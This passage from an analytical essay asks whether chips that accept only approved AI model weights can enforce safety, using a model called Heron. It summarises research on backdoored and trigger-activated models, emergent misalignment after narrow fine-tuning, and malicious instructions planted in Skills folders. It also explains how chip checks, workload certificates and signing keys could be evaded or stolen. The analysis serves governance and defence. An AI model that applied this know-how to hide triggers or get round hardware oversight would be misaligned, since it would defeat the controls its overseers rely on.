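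They also considered ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The bank could require the company to train the classifier with random numbers supplied by someone else, and to prove that it had trained it correctly. This adds a lot of work and suits a company that supplies only computing power, not one that brings its own methods. The bank could also train the classifier a little further, but the signature-based backdoor can survive that. Or it could add random noise to every input, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large the hidden alterations are.

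*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender can learn to recognise it by running the same training, with no more examples than the attacker used. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the trigger was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

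This result gives an authority limited help, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which may become available only after an attack. It also doesn't cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights or plants through the random numbers. An authority that receives a finished copy of Heron from a stranger doesn't know how the stranger made it, so it can't assume that the result applies.

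### Small changes with large effects

Weight distance avoids all questions about behaviour. The chip subtracts each weight in the new file from the matching weight in the approved one, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root:

distance = √( (w₁ − v₁)² + (w₂ − v₂)² + … )

The reordered copy may be very far from Heron by this measure, although it computes the same thing. The chip could fix that by restoring the original order before measuring. A worse problem is that any limit that accepts the quantized copy can also accept the fine-tuned one. With a quantization scale of 0.01, rounding moves each weight by up to 0.005, and typically by about 0.0029. Over 8 billion weights, the distance is 0.0029 × √(8 × 10⁹), or about 260. If fine-tuning moves every weight by 0.0005, the distance is only about 45.

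Rounding errors partly cancel out, as random bit flips do. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, which can have more effect than random changes of the same size, as in Liu and Tsai's scaling test.

Counting the changed weights works no better. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports the effect of setting a few weights to zero in ten models. Five of the models collapsed. Zeroing one weight out of about 7 billion reduced Mistral-7B's score on a four-choice science test from 80.3 to 25.6 per cent, about what guessing would give. In the other five, zeroing two weights had no measurable effect. This difference may come from how the researchers chose the weights. For the models that collapsed, they used positions that earlier work had identified from unusual internal activity. For the other five, they picked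 the largest weights, and the lack of effect shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

Small changes to a model's weights can add ability as well as break it. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted a Qwen model with about 7.6 billion weights by training only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Its score on a set of school maths problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent. In another experiment with harder training problems, 13 numbers raised its average over six maths tests from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 from training every weight. The untrained model scored 88.2 on the school problems in that second experiment, so part of the jump from 76 may reflect how the researchers posed the questions. The gain on the harder tests is better evidence. That gain needed reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and the 13 numbers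 made small changes throughout the network. Limiting how much information a fine-tune adds would therefore not reliably limit how much it changes what the model can do.

The effects of fine-tuning can also spread well beyond the subject of the training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Other researchers have found the same pattern with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest ordinary kind, which has only 16,384 trained numbers for a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns.

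*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar results for three narrow fine-tunes, on medicine, finance and sport. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, with eight answers to each, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time. An evaluator who tests a medical version of Heron only on medical questions could miss this misalignment.

Betley and colleagues distinguish these models from ones trained to comply with harmful requests, which don't show the same broad hostility. They also produced models that were misaligned only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. An ordinary-looking fine-tune can therefore have the problems of both the fine-tuned copy and the trigger copy.

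### Shared lineage

Lineage tests check where a model came from. Zhu and colleagues compare the hidden units of two models and pair each unit in one with the most similar unit in the other. If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, unit 1 will usually pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models started from separate random weights, the pairing will be random. With four units, all four would match by chance one time in 24. With thousands of units, even a partial match is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence.

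The researchers tried this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, and it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained further, by 37.5 per cent of the original amount. The test fails if someone reorders the units after fine-tuning, so the researchers developed a second one that aligns the units first. The second test can't give exact probabilities, but it separated the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, and it still worked after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It could also show which layers of one Llama model had been used in a smaller one.

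Other tests need less access. *TokenPrint* (2026) gives a model 250 factual prompts and records which tokens its later layers favour. It then scores the overlap between two models' tokens from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). An 8-bit copy scored 0.92 against its original, and 4-bit copies scored 0.82 to 0.85. The highest score between different models in the comparison group was 0.81, so the margin for 4-bit copies is very small.

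*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. The test counts how often two models produce the same next token, then checks whether unrelated models with similar abilities, used as controls, agree as often. For a French model that writes Python, the best controls would be other French models that write Python. *Stemma* (2026) warns that tests which depend on particular answers can become unreliable when someone changes the prompt or adapts the model, and reports better results with a method designed to avoid this problem.

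All four copies descend from Heron, so an allowlist based on lineage would approve the fine-tuned copy and the trigger copy, the two it most needs to reject. Lineage would be more useful for a blocklist. If an authority banned Heron, a lineage test could catch descendants with new hashes, which could reasonably be banned too until someone had examined them. But the test might miss a model trained from scratch on Heron's answers, since Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent.

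### Certifying properties instead of files

Computer security ran into a similar problem two decades ago. People relying on a machine usually care about something more general than its exact software, such as whether it keeps their data private. But every software update changed the hash, even if the machine was as private as before. In 2004, a team at IBM in Zurich and another pair of researchers, Sadeghi and Stüble, proposed attesting to such properties instead, an approach called property-based attestation. *Tree-formed Verification Data for Trusted Platforms* (2010) lists both papers and a 2006 protocol for putting the idea into practice.

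In a typical scheme, a trusted authority certifies which software configurations have a given property, and a machine then shows that its own configuration is one of those certified. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Groß, 2020) notes another advantage: the machine needn't reveal which configuration it has.

The scheme still relied on hashes. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that a property certificate still certifies reference measurements. To connect a property of the source code to the running program, the verifier has to trust the certifier or rebuild the program independently, which requires access to the source. The verifier no longer had to keep a list of acceptable hashes, but somebody else did. For Heron, an authority would examine the 4-bit copy, decide that it was safe and certify its hash, and the chip would still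 check for an exact match.

*PAL\*M* (2026) adapts property attestation to large generative models. Programs on the machine measure the inputs and outputs relevant to a property, and the verifier compares the measurements with reference values from a trusted authority. *Attestable Audit* proposes using hardware to certify an audit of private code, which can cover any property that a program can compute. For example, an audit could establish that Heron scored at least 95 per cent on a particular safety test, but not that Heron is safe, because nobody has written a program that decides whether a model is safe.

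Cryptographic proofs have the same limit, since even a fast and complete one would establish only which registered weights had run. *Seal, Then Sample* describes proofs that a registered model produced a particular answer. For a model with 70 billion weights, registration took about 5.4 hours and each answer took another 13.9 hours, though a verifier without the weights could check the proof in 46 seconds. To save time, the system proved only five of the computation's 163 parts.

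### What a chip could decide

| Criterion | Reordered copy | Quantized copy | Fine-tuned copy | Trigger copy | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalence | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Nobody, for large models in general |
| Average difference in outputs | Accepts | Accepts if the tolerance is loose | May accept at the same tolerance | Accepts | An evaluator, by sampling |
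| Test-set agreement | Accepts | Usually accepts | Refuses if the prompts cover the change | Accepts unless a prompt contains the trigger | An evaluator |
| Weight distance | Refuses unless the chip restores the order | Accepts if the limit is loose | May accept at the same limit | May accept | The chip |
| Shared lineage | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | The chip or an evaluator |

A chip could easily compute weight distance. For Heron, this would take about 24 billion operations, roughly as much arithmetic as generating one or two tokens, though the chip would also need access to the approved weights. Testing lineage takes more work, but a chip could do it once, when loading a model, by comparing the two sets of weights. Neither measure distinguishes the fine-tuned copy from harmless copies.

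Test-set agreement does better, and a chip could run a short test before accepting a model. But somebody has to choose the prompts and decide which answers are acceptable. A fixed test stored in every chip would also soon be out of date, and a publisher could train a model to pass it. An outside evaluator therefore has to do the important part of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly separates finding out which model ran from checking that the model has the required properties, and adds that someone must also determine whether those properties address the danger.

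In 2024, Scher and Thiergart warned that the science of evaluating models was at an early stage, so many important properties might remain impossible to verify even with secure chips. Better evaluations would not remove the difficulty of detecting secret triggers, because there are too many possible prompts to test and, in some cases, cryptography hides the trigger.

Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that a chip can tell on its own which variants of an approved model are harmless. A weaker version is plausible, where an evaluator examines each variant and the chip checks for the exact file the evaluator approved. This would work well for reordered and quantized copies, because others can repeat or reverse the conversion, and it would catch many harmful fine-tunes. If someone has hidden a trigger well, though, the evaluator would have to rely on knowing who trained the model and how.

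## Whether restricting weights restricts what a chip can compute

Premise 3 is that limiting the weights a chip accepts also limits what the chip can do. But an accelerator multiplies and adds arrays of numbers, and nothing in the arithmetic marks one array as weights and another as input. Here is a product of two small arrays, with a semicolon between rows:

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

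Each number in the result combines a row from the left array with a column from the right, so the first is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The left array could hold a layer's weights, and the columns (5, 7) and (6, 8) would then be two inputs. A programmer who writes inputs as rows would put the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 4) on the left and the weights on the right. In a graphics program, the left array could stretch a picture, and the columns on the right could be two of its points. The chip does the same eight multiplications and four additions in all three cases.

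Requiring every multiplication to use signed weights wouldn't solve this problem, because it would also block approved language models such as Heron. These models relate the words of a prompt to each other in a step called attention, which multiplies numbers computed from one word by numbers computed from another, and neither set of numbers contains weights.

Someone therefore has to state which data are weights. If a chip ran only one approved program for language models, the program's author could identify the weights once and the authority could check that claim. But data-centre GPUs also run weather simulations, graphics, and software written after the authority set its rules. For that work, the authority must either examine each program or trust the owner's statement that the data are not a model.

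One objection to restricting weights is that an owner could use some other computation in place of a refused model. Another is that an approved model can behave in new ways when people give it new prompts, documents or tools. Better checks on code would help detect false statements about what a program does, but they would not stop anyone from giving an approved model a new prompt.

### Other computation in place of a refused model

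In principle, restricting weights does not restrict what a programmable chip can compute. A neural network is a long list of multiplications, additions and a few other simple functions, and any programmable chip with enough memory and time can perform these operations. Rice's theorem (1953) also rules out any general method for deciding what an arbitrary program computes.

Petrie and Aarne raise the theorem but find it unclear how much it matters for accelerators. The theorem concerns programs in general, including ones that may never stop, whereas much of the work on accelerators is a finite list of array operations. A complete check of such a list is possible in principle but can be impractically slow, for example when comparing two large networks. A monitor that logs each operation as it happens also doesn't need to predict which way a program will branch.

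In practice, the problem is that an owner can make a false statement that the chip can't catch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that software can't work out the role of data from where they enter or leave a cluster. Data that arrive from outside may not be training data, and the data that leave may not be the finished weights. Unlike a hospital, someone who wants to run the stripped version of Heron on private hardware has a reason to lie about this, and an allowlist is meant to stop that person.

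### Approved weights as a general-purpose computer

Even if the chip works perfectly and runs only Heron, exactly as the authority approved it, there is no theoretical limit on what people could compute with it.

The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, and it can compute anything a digital computer can. Researchers had already proved that for every computable function, there is a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) that can compute it. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single transformer with fixed weights can compute all of these functions, given the right prompt for each.

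The prompt contains a program in a very small language. Its instructions move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or halt. This program changes a 0 to a 1 and a 1 to a 0:

- Instruction 0: if the symbol is 1, go to instruction 3.
- Instruction 1: write 1.
- Instruction 2: halt.
- Instruction 3: write 0.
- Instruction 4: halt.

The transformer follows the program in its prompt by writing out each step as text, which it rereads to keep track of its place. A calculation that takes t steps on a Turing machine needs at most about t log t written steps. The same weights compute something else when the prompt contains a different program.

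Qiu and colleagues designed their transformer by hand for the proof and assumed exact arithmetic. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) removes that assumption. It proves that a transformer of fixed size and precision is enough, and that the length of its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, determines how much memory the calculation can use.

Commercial language models can also act as general-purpose computers. One such computer, called a Lag system, keeps a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two, finds the rule for that pair, adds the result to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If a rule turns AB into D, the string ABC becomes BCD. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) reports that one set of standing instructions made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly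 apply all 2,027 rules of a Lag system. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and used an open-weight Llama 4 model.

Lewandowski and colleagues also got untrained networks with random weights to apply every rule by training a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but not more powerful as a computer. The weights contribute little here, because the model only has to act as a lookup table with 1,857 entries. The computing power comes from repeating the lookup on a string that can keep growing. An authority therefore couldn't avoid the problem by choosing which weights to approve.

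It doesn't follow that anyone could usefully run a refused model inside an approved one. Heron needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations to produce one token. Even if an approved model could simulate one operation with every token it wrote, at 1,000 tokens a second, a single token from the stripped version of Heron would take

1.6 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 1,000 = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 185 days.

The known constructions are slower than that. According to *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), the fixed-size transformer has to generate on the order of s tokens for each step of a Turing machine that uses s cells of memory. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes designs that need only about the square root of s tokens per step, or fewer with a larger network. For a million cells, this reduces the number of tokens per step from roughly a million to a thousand,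 but simulating a model with 8 billion weights would still be far too slow to be practical.

### What prompts and tools change in practice

Ordinary prompts are a more serious problem for premise 3, because a trained model can learn from text without simulating anything. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn et al., 2025) proves that a prompt has the same effect on a model's output as a particular change to its weights.

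Suppose a layer's weights are the array with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the layer would normally receive the input (1, 0) and output (1, 3). Earlier text in the prompt changes the input to (1, 1), so the layer outputs (3, 7) instead. A layer with rows (3, 2) and (7, 4) would have output (3, 7) from the original input. The prompt has the same effect as changing two of the four weights, but the weights in memory still have the approved hash.

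*Learning without training* (2025) had shown that changing a model's weights can reproduce the effect of a prompt, but for a simpler kind of layer. Goldwaser and colleagues extended the result to whole models with modern designs and tested it on Google's Gemma 3. In one test, they prompted the model to write a weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot. With the calculated weight changes and no prompt, the model wrote the same forecast as the original did with the prompt.

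The weight changes are as small in structure as the smallest ordinary adapter, but the researchers had to recalculate them for every token, so a prompt is not equivalent to one fixed fine-tune. The proof converts any prompt into a weight change, but it doesn't provide a prompt for every weight change, so some fine-tuned versions of Heron may have no equivalent prompt. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares fine-tuning a model on new data with putting the data in its context window. If the data fit in the window, fine-tuning can do better only to the extent that the model makes poor use of what it reads.

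The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from tests of Skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that a model can open while it works. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, on 87 professional tasks. It barred Skills that contained the answers. With Skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. The table gives some of the results.

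| Model | Harness | Passed without Skills | Passed with Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% |

With Skills, GLM 5.1 did better than GPT-5.5 without them. The same Claude model with the same Skills had a pass rate 8 points higher in Claude Code than in OpenHands. On the cybersecurity tasks, where an authority might worry most, Skills raised the average pass rate from 29.5 to 48.4 per cent. Adding Skills or switching the harness did not change any weights, so an allowlist would have permitted both.

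A stronger model can also pass on what it knows this way. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) had a strong model attempt a set of tasks, turned its successful attempts into Skills, and gave these to three weaker models. The weaker models' pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points. On simulated household chores, the gain was similar to or larger than what other researchers had reported for repeated fine-tuning. The researchers work for Zep AI, which sells this service. The main tests reused tasks the strong model had already attempted, so they don't show that the Skills help with new ones. The paper also cites a study in which malicious instructions in Skills succeeded up to 80 per cent of the time against leading models.

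The gains from inputs are limited too. When Li and colleagues had three models write their own Skills first, the models scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did without Skills. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), models had to search a large collection for useful files and adapt them. This added only 4.1 to 5.6 points on a general benchmark with no ready-made Skills, and the adapting step lowered one model's score on SkillsBench.

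Models are also poor at learning entirely new material from text. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with material absent from their training data, and Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page gives fictional legal systems and invented game rules as examples. In February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks. *CL-bench Life* (2026) used messier material, such as group chats, and the best of ten models solved 19.3 per cent in April. Developers have released much stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what people can now do with a prompt.

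Premise 3 is therefore partly right. Weights do limit what a model can do in practice, and no folder of instructions is likely to turn an 8-billion-weight Heron into a leading model. But an authority that tests Heron alone will underestimate what it can do. It would have to test Heron with good instructions and tools and leave a margin for better ones, because people will keep writing them after Heron is approved. Li and colleagues found just over 2 million Skills already in circulation.

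### Approving the code as well

One reply is to approve programs along with weights, because a chip that checked only the code would still multiply any matrices it received. Petrie and Aarne describe a stricter arrangement in which developers can use the hardware only through a framework with a limited set of functions. The framework could require developers to specify a model's size and number of layers before loading it, and omit the functions that a forbidden workload would need. Nobody would then have to guess what a program was for, so honest users would face fewer false alarms.

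The framework would limit developers to what its designers had allowed for. If it required a full description of every calculation in advance, it would exclude mixture-of-experts models, in which the parts of the network used for each token are determined only as the model runs. The Llama 4 model in Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment is one of these. A physicist with a new kind of simulation would have to wait for somebody to add the necessary functions. Adapting PyTorch, a popular program for building models, would be quicker than writing a framework from scratch, but its developers did not design it to withstand attacks.

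Approved code could also control what reaches the model. Gloria Z suggests requiring every request to pass through safety filters and access controls inside a trusted execution environment, so that the operator never reads users' conversations. A second private system would decide what to do about flagged requests. This is the only one of these replies that deals directly with prompts, but it requires approving whole services instead of models. The law firm could no longer connect Heron to its own document search without approval, and the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions.

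### Declaring what memory holds

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes workload certificates, which are signed records of what a cluster has run. System software on the cluster would produce them in four steps:

1. The owner declares whether the job is training or inference, and which parts of memory or which data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data.
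2. The software checks the declaration against the code and the data as the job runs. During training, for example, chips regularly combine their results to update the weights, so data that the owner has declared as weights should move in that pattern.
3. The software checks that the model has the required properties, such as having passed a safety test.
4. The verifier checks that the certificates account for all the cluster's computing time.

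If a cluster of 1,000 chips runs for 30 days, it uses 720,000 chip-hours. If the certificates cover 700,000 of them, the owner has to explain the other 20,000, or about 2.8 per cent. The chips could also keep a secure count of certificates so that the owner can't omit one unnoticed.

The second step is the hardest, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists it as an open research problem. Recording every operation would also produce a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, so a cluster of 100,000 would produce a gigabyte a second, or 86 terabytes a day. The devices would have to share the work of checking the record or keep only summaries.

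Certificates would also not cover small users, because the proposal applies to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. Heron runs on a single accelerator, so the person with a private copy of the stripped version would not have to file a declaration.

Work that involves no AI model has no weights to declare, so it has to be handled separately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives five options for doing this, and the table shows how each would apply to a weather bureau.

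| Option | What the weather bureau would do | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Use chips not specialised for AI | Run its simulation on CPUs | The work may be slower or more expensive |
| Do the task with a neural network | Replace the simulation with a trained weather model | The network needs approval and may be less reliable in unusual weather |
| Develop a check for this kind of work | Save the simulation's state at intervals so that a verifier can rerun parts of it | Every new kind of work needs its own check |
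| Classify the work as non-AI | Let the verifier analyse its code or the way its data move | The classifier will make mistakes |
| Allow full inspection | Show the verifier everything | This is unsuitable for secret work |

A weather bureau could probably accept full inspection, but a drug company or a weapons laboratory could not, and would depend on classifiers. Petrie and Aarne expect classifiers to raise some false alarms and miss some forbidden work. They suggest that a company unwilling to reveal the work behind a false alarm could supply a small harmless example that triggers the same alarm. An owner who doesn't mind getting caught could keep trying until some forbidden work passed, but others would have to worry that a better classifier might later search the old records.

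### Rerunning declared work

A verifier can test a declaration by repeating a random sample of the work. For a physics simulation, it reruns the program from one saved state and checks that the result matches the next. As with test prompts, if 3,000 samples all match, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a thousand of the declared results are false.

A matching rerun shows that the declared program produces the declared result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds a second requirement, that nobody could practically have produced the record without running the program. Nobody yet knows which checks are enough to guarantee this, and the program might not do what its owner claims. Rerunning also can't reveal work the owner never declared, so it has to be combined with an accounting of computing time.

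The owner also has to keep its inputs, which may include users' private conversations, and control or record anything that makes the arithmetic vary between runs. Rerunning happens after a job has run, so a chip can't use it to determine whether to refuse the job.

### Chips that can do less

The surest way to prevent other computation is to build a chip that is incapable of it. If a manufacturer fixed Heron's weights in the circuitry, the chip could not multiply by any others, and nobody would have to declare anything. It also couldn't run a simulation, a fine-tuned version of Heron, or a version that corrected a flaw. The secure weight module, with its write-once memory and narrow interface, is a less extreme version of this approach. It would store weights in a separate part of the hardware, so the chip could identify which numbers to check, and one design could serve many models. The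 ordinary accelerators that buyers used for everything else would still need some other check.

Neither design restricts prompts, so people could give a Heron chip the same instructions, documents and tools as any other copy of Heron.

### Slowing unapproved work instead of blocking it

An imperfect check may still be useful if getting past it makes the forbidden work inefficient. Petrie and Aarne think such a check could be worthwhile in some situations. A chip could also deliberately slow down any program it doesn't recognise.

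How much it helps to slow down unapproved code depends on how much computing the harm requires. Suppose a GPU can produce 5,000 tokens a second from Heron, shared among many users. At a hundredth of that speed it would produce 50 a second, which is faster than most people read. Even at a ten-thousandth, it would produce 43,200 tokens a day. A slowdown could therefore make it uneconomic to offer a refused model to millions of people, but it would do little to stop one patient person who needs a few pages of dangerous advice. A hundredfold slowdown would also make a one-day climate simulation take 100 days, unless somebody had approved its code.

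## Who signs, who holds the keys, and how approval is withdrawn

Premise 4 is that the world can trust someone to sign and withdraw approvals. An honest approver is not enough, because separate keys control which chips count as genuine, what firmware they load and which models they accept, and a thief could misuse each key in a different way.

| Power | Likely holder | What a thief with the key could do | What the thief could not do with that key alone |
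|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying a chip's identity | The chipmaker | Send valid-looking reports from chips that don't exist | Make a genuine chip run an unapproved model |
| Changing the firmware | The chipmaker | Give willing owners a version without the check | Alter a chip whose owner won't install it |
| Approving a model | The signing authority | Make every covered chip accept a dangerous model | Change a chip's firmware or fake its identity |

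Theft of the approval key would do the most widespread damage. The thief could sign the version of Heron without safeguards and post the weights and signature online, and anyone could then run them on an unmodified chip. A stolen firmware key is useful only on chips whose owners install the altered firmware, though an owner who wants to remove the check would do so.

The holder of one key can also override the holder of another. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes offline licensing, in which a chip stops computing unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The regulator signs licences and the chipmaker signs firmware. But the firmware contains the regulator's public key, so anyone who can sign firmware can replace that key with their own. If an allowlist worked this way, the chipmaker could overrule the approving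 authority on any model.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* avoids the problem by building the public key into the chip's circuitry. That key can't be replaced if the matching private key is stolen, which makes the paper's suggestion of separate keys for separate batches of chips important. Petrie and Aarne would keep the key replaceable but have the guarantee processor reject any firmware unless enough of the designated parties have signed it. Small changes could need fewer signatures than a complete update. An update that changes who approves later updates should need the most.

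### Who vouches for the chip

Manufacturers usually create and certify each chip's secret key. Gloria Z considers this need to trust the manufacturer the hardest part of trusted hardware to accept. A chip could instead derive its key from tiny physical differences that arise in manufacturing, so the manufacturer would never need a copy. But somebody would still have to confirm that each key belonged to a real chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own table of the chips' public keys. Outsiders could then compare the tables, and a made-up chip would appear in some tables but not others.

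Verifiers currently rely on Nvidia for the expected measurements and the status of certificates. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* also describes an Nvidia service that compares a chip's report with those measurements. Intel offers a verifier that can do this comparison locally, but it still depends on Nvidia for the expected measurements and certificate status. In the example in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, a certificate status response is valid for 24 hours, so a verifier that reused it could trust a chip for up to a day after Nvidia had withdrawn the chip's certificate.

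### Who could approve models

A developer knows its own model best and could sign it on the day of release. But if developers sign their own models, as in the first stage of Russell's plan, a careless one could approve a dangerous model.

The chipmaker already has the other two keys and a way to deliver updates. Petrie argues that chipmakers should distribute licences but not decide who gets them, because refusing a customer brings bad publicity. Model approvals would create a worse conflict of interest, because Nvidia publishes its own models and would be judging competitors' products as well as its customers' requests.

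A national regulator could demand access for testing, and courts could review its decisions. It would also be a single target for government pressure or intruders, and its decisions would bind chip owners in other countries.

Competing certifiers would give developers an alternative to a slow or biased office, but a developer could keep applying until one said yes. Suppose there are ten certifiers, and each independently approves 2 per cent of dangerous models by mistake. A developer who applied to all ten would get at least one approval with probability

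1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Requiring two approvals would reduce this to about 1.6 per cent. In practice the certifiers would probably use similar tests and make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

When approval from any one of many certifiers is enough, an intruder needs to break into only one of them, as happened on the web in 2011. Browsers then generally accepted a certificate for any website from any authority they trusted. That summer an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. Someone used that certificate to impersonate Google to about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the Google one, which came to light in late August after a user in Iran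 reported a browser warning.

DigiNotar's records were too unreliable for anyone to list all the false certificates, so browser makers stopped trusting the company altogether. This also affected its genuine customers, including Dutch government services, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. If a model authority's records were as unreliable, chips could either keep trusting its key or reject it and stop running every model the authority had approved, including those that hospitals were using.

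An international body could avoid depending on one company or government, provided that its members shared the power to sign.

### Any five of seven

The simplest way to share signing power is to give each of seven parties its own key and have the chip count valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that does this. It ignores unknown signers, counts each party once, and accepts the file when the count reaches the required number.

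A threshold signature gives the same protection, but the chip can verify it like an ordinary signature. The parties divide one private key into shares so that any five of the seven can sign together, but four can't. For a simpler example, suppose there are three parties and any two are enough. Let the secret be 7, the height at which the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis. The parties each receive one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. A five-of-seven scheme replaces the line with a curve that takes five points to determine. Real schemes use very large numbers and modular arithmetic, and the parties can sign without ever assembling the key in one place.

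If approval needs k of n signatures, k parties must collude to approve a bad model, and n − k + 1 can block a good one. For example, if five of seven parties must sign, any three can block approval because only four are left to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the blocking number as n − k, which is one too low. That would be two in this example, but if two parties refuse, the other five can still approve the model.

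| Signatures needed, out of seven | Parties that must collude to approve | Parties that can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

Suppose approving a model requires signatures from five of seven parties, and each party independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its key in a given year. The chance that an attacker gets five or more keys is about 6 in a million, compared with 5 per cent for a single signer. The chance that three or more parties lose control, enough to block approvals, is about 0.4 per cent. These figures are too optimistic if several parties buy the same security product or take orders from the same ally.

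The number of signatures required also determines whose attitude to risk prevails. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours requiring every major state or bloc to sign new rules, and points out that the most risk-tolerant of them then decides how strict the rules can be. But if adding a model to an allowlist requires every signature, the most cautious party decides, because the chip refuses the model until everyone signs. If revocation also requires every signature, the most risk-tolerant party can keep a dangerous model running. An authority should therefore require fewer signatures to withdraw an approval than to grant one.

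### Protecting keys and publishing approvals

Signers usually keep important keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without letting the key out. This makes a key hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the computer connected to the module may still be able to get a false approval signed. DigiNotar's intruder, for example, issued certificates through the company's own servers. Each of the seven parties should examine the model's hash and the test results itself before signing. If all seven automatically sign whatever a central office sends them, an intruder needs to deceive only that office.

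If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys that authorise chips, the chips would stop working permanently. To guard against this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

Companies have made simpler mistakes with keys that protect PCs. Secure Boot, a feature of most modern PCs, allows only software with a trusted signature to run while the machine starts. The holder of the top-level key, called the platform key, can authorise changes to the other keys. In July 2024 the security firm Binarly disclosed that PC makers had shipped machines with test platform keys from a firmware supplier instead of creating their own, a problem it called PKfail. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), many of these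 keys carried labels such as "DO NOT TRUST", but no software checked for the label.

One of the private keys leaked in late 2022, and TechSpot reports that more than 200 models relied on it. SecurityWeek's *PKfail Vulnerability Allows Secure Boot Bypass on Hundreds of Computer Models* dates the first affected firmware to May 2012 and the latest to June 2024. Binarly later raised its count of models with test keys to 972. Supermicro and Dell fixed their products, while Intel replied that it no longer supported its affected products. The firmware company Phoenix said every independent firmware supplier had at some time had a customer who failed to replace test keys.

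After PKfail, the computer maker Clevo made a similar mistake. The CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) describes how Clevo included private firmware-signing keys in the update packages it gave to customers.

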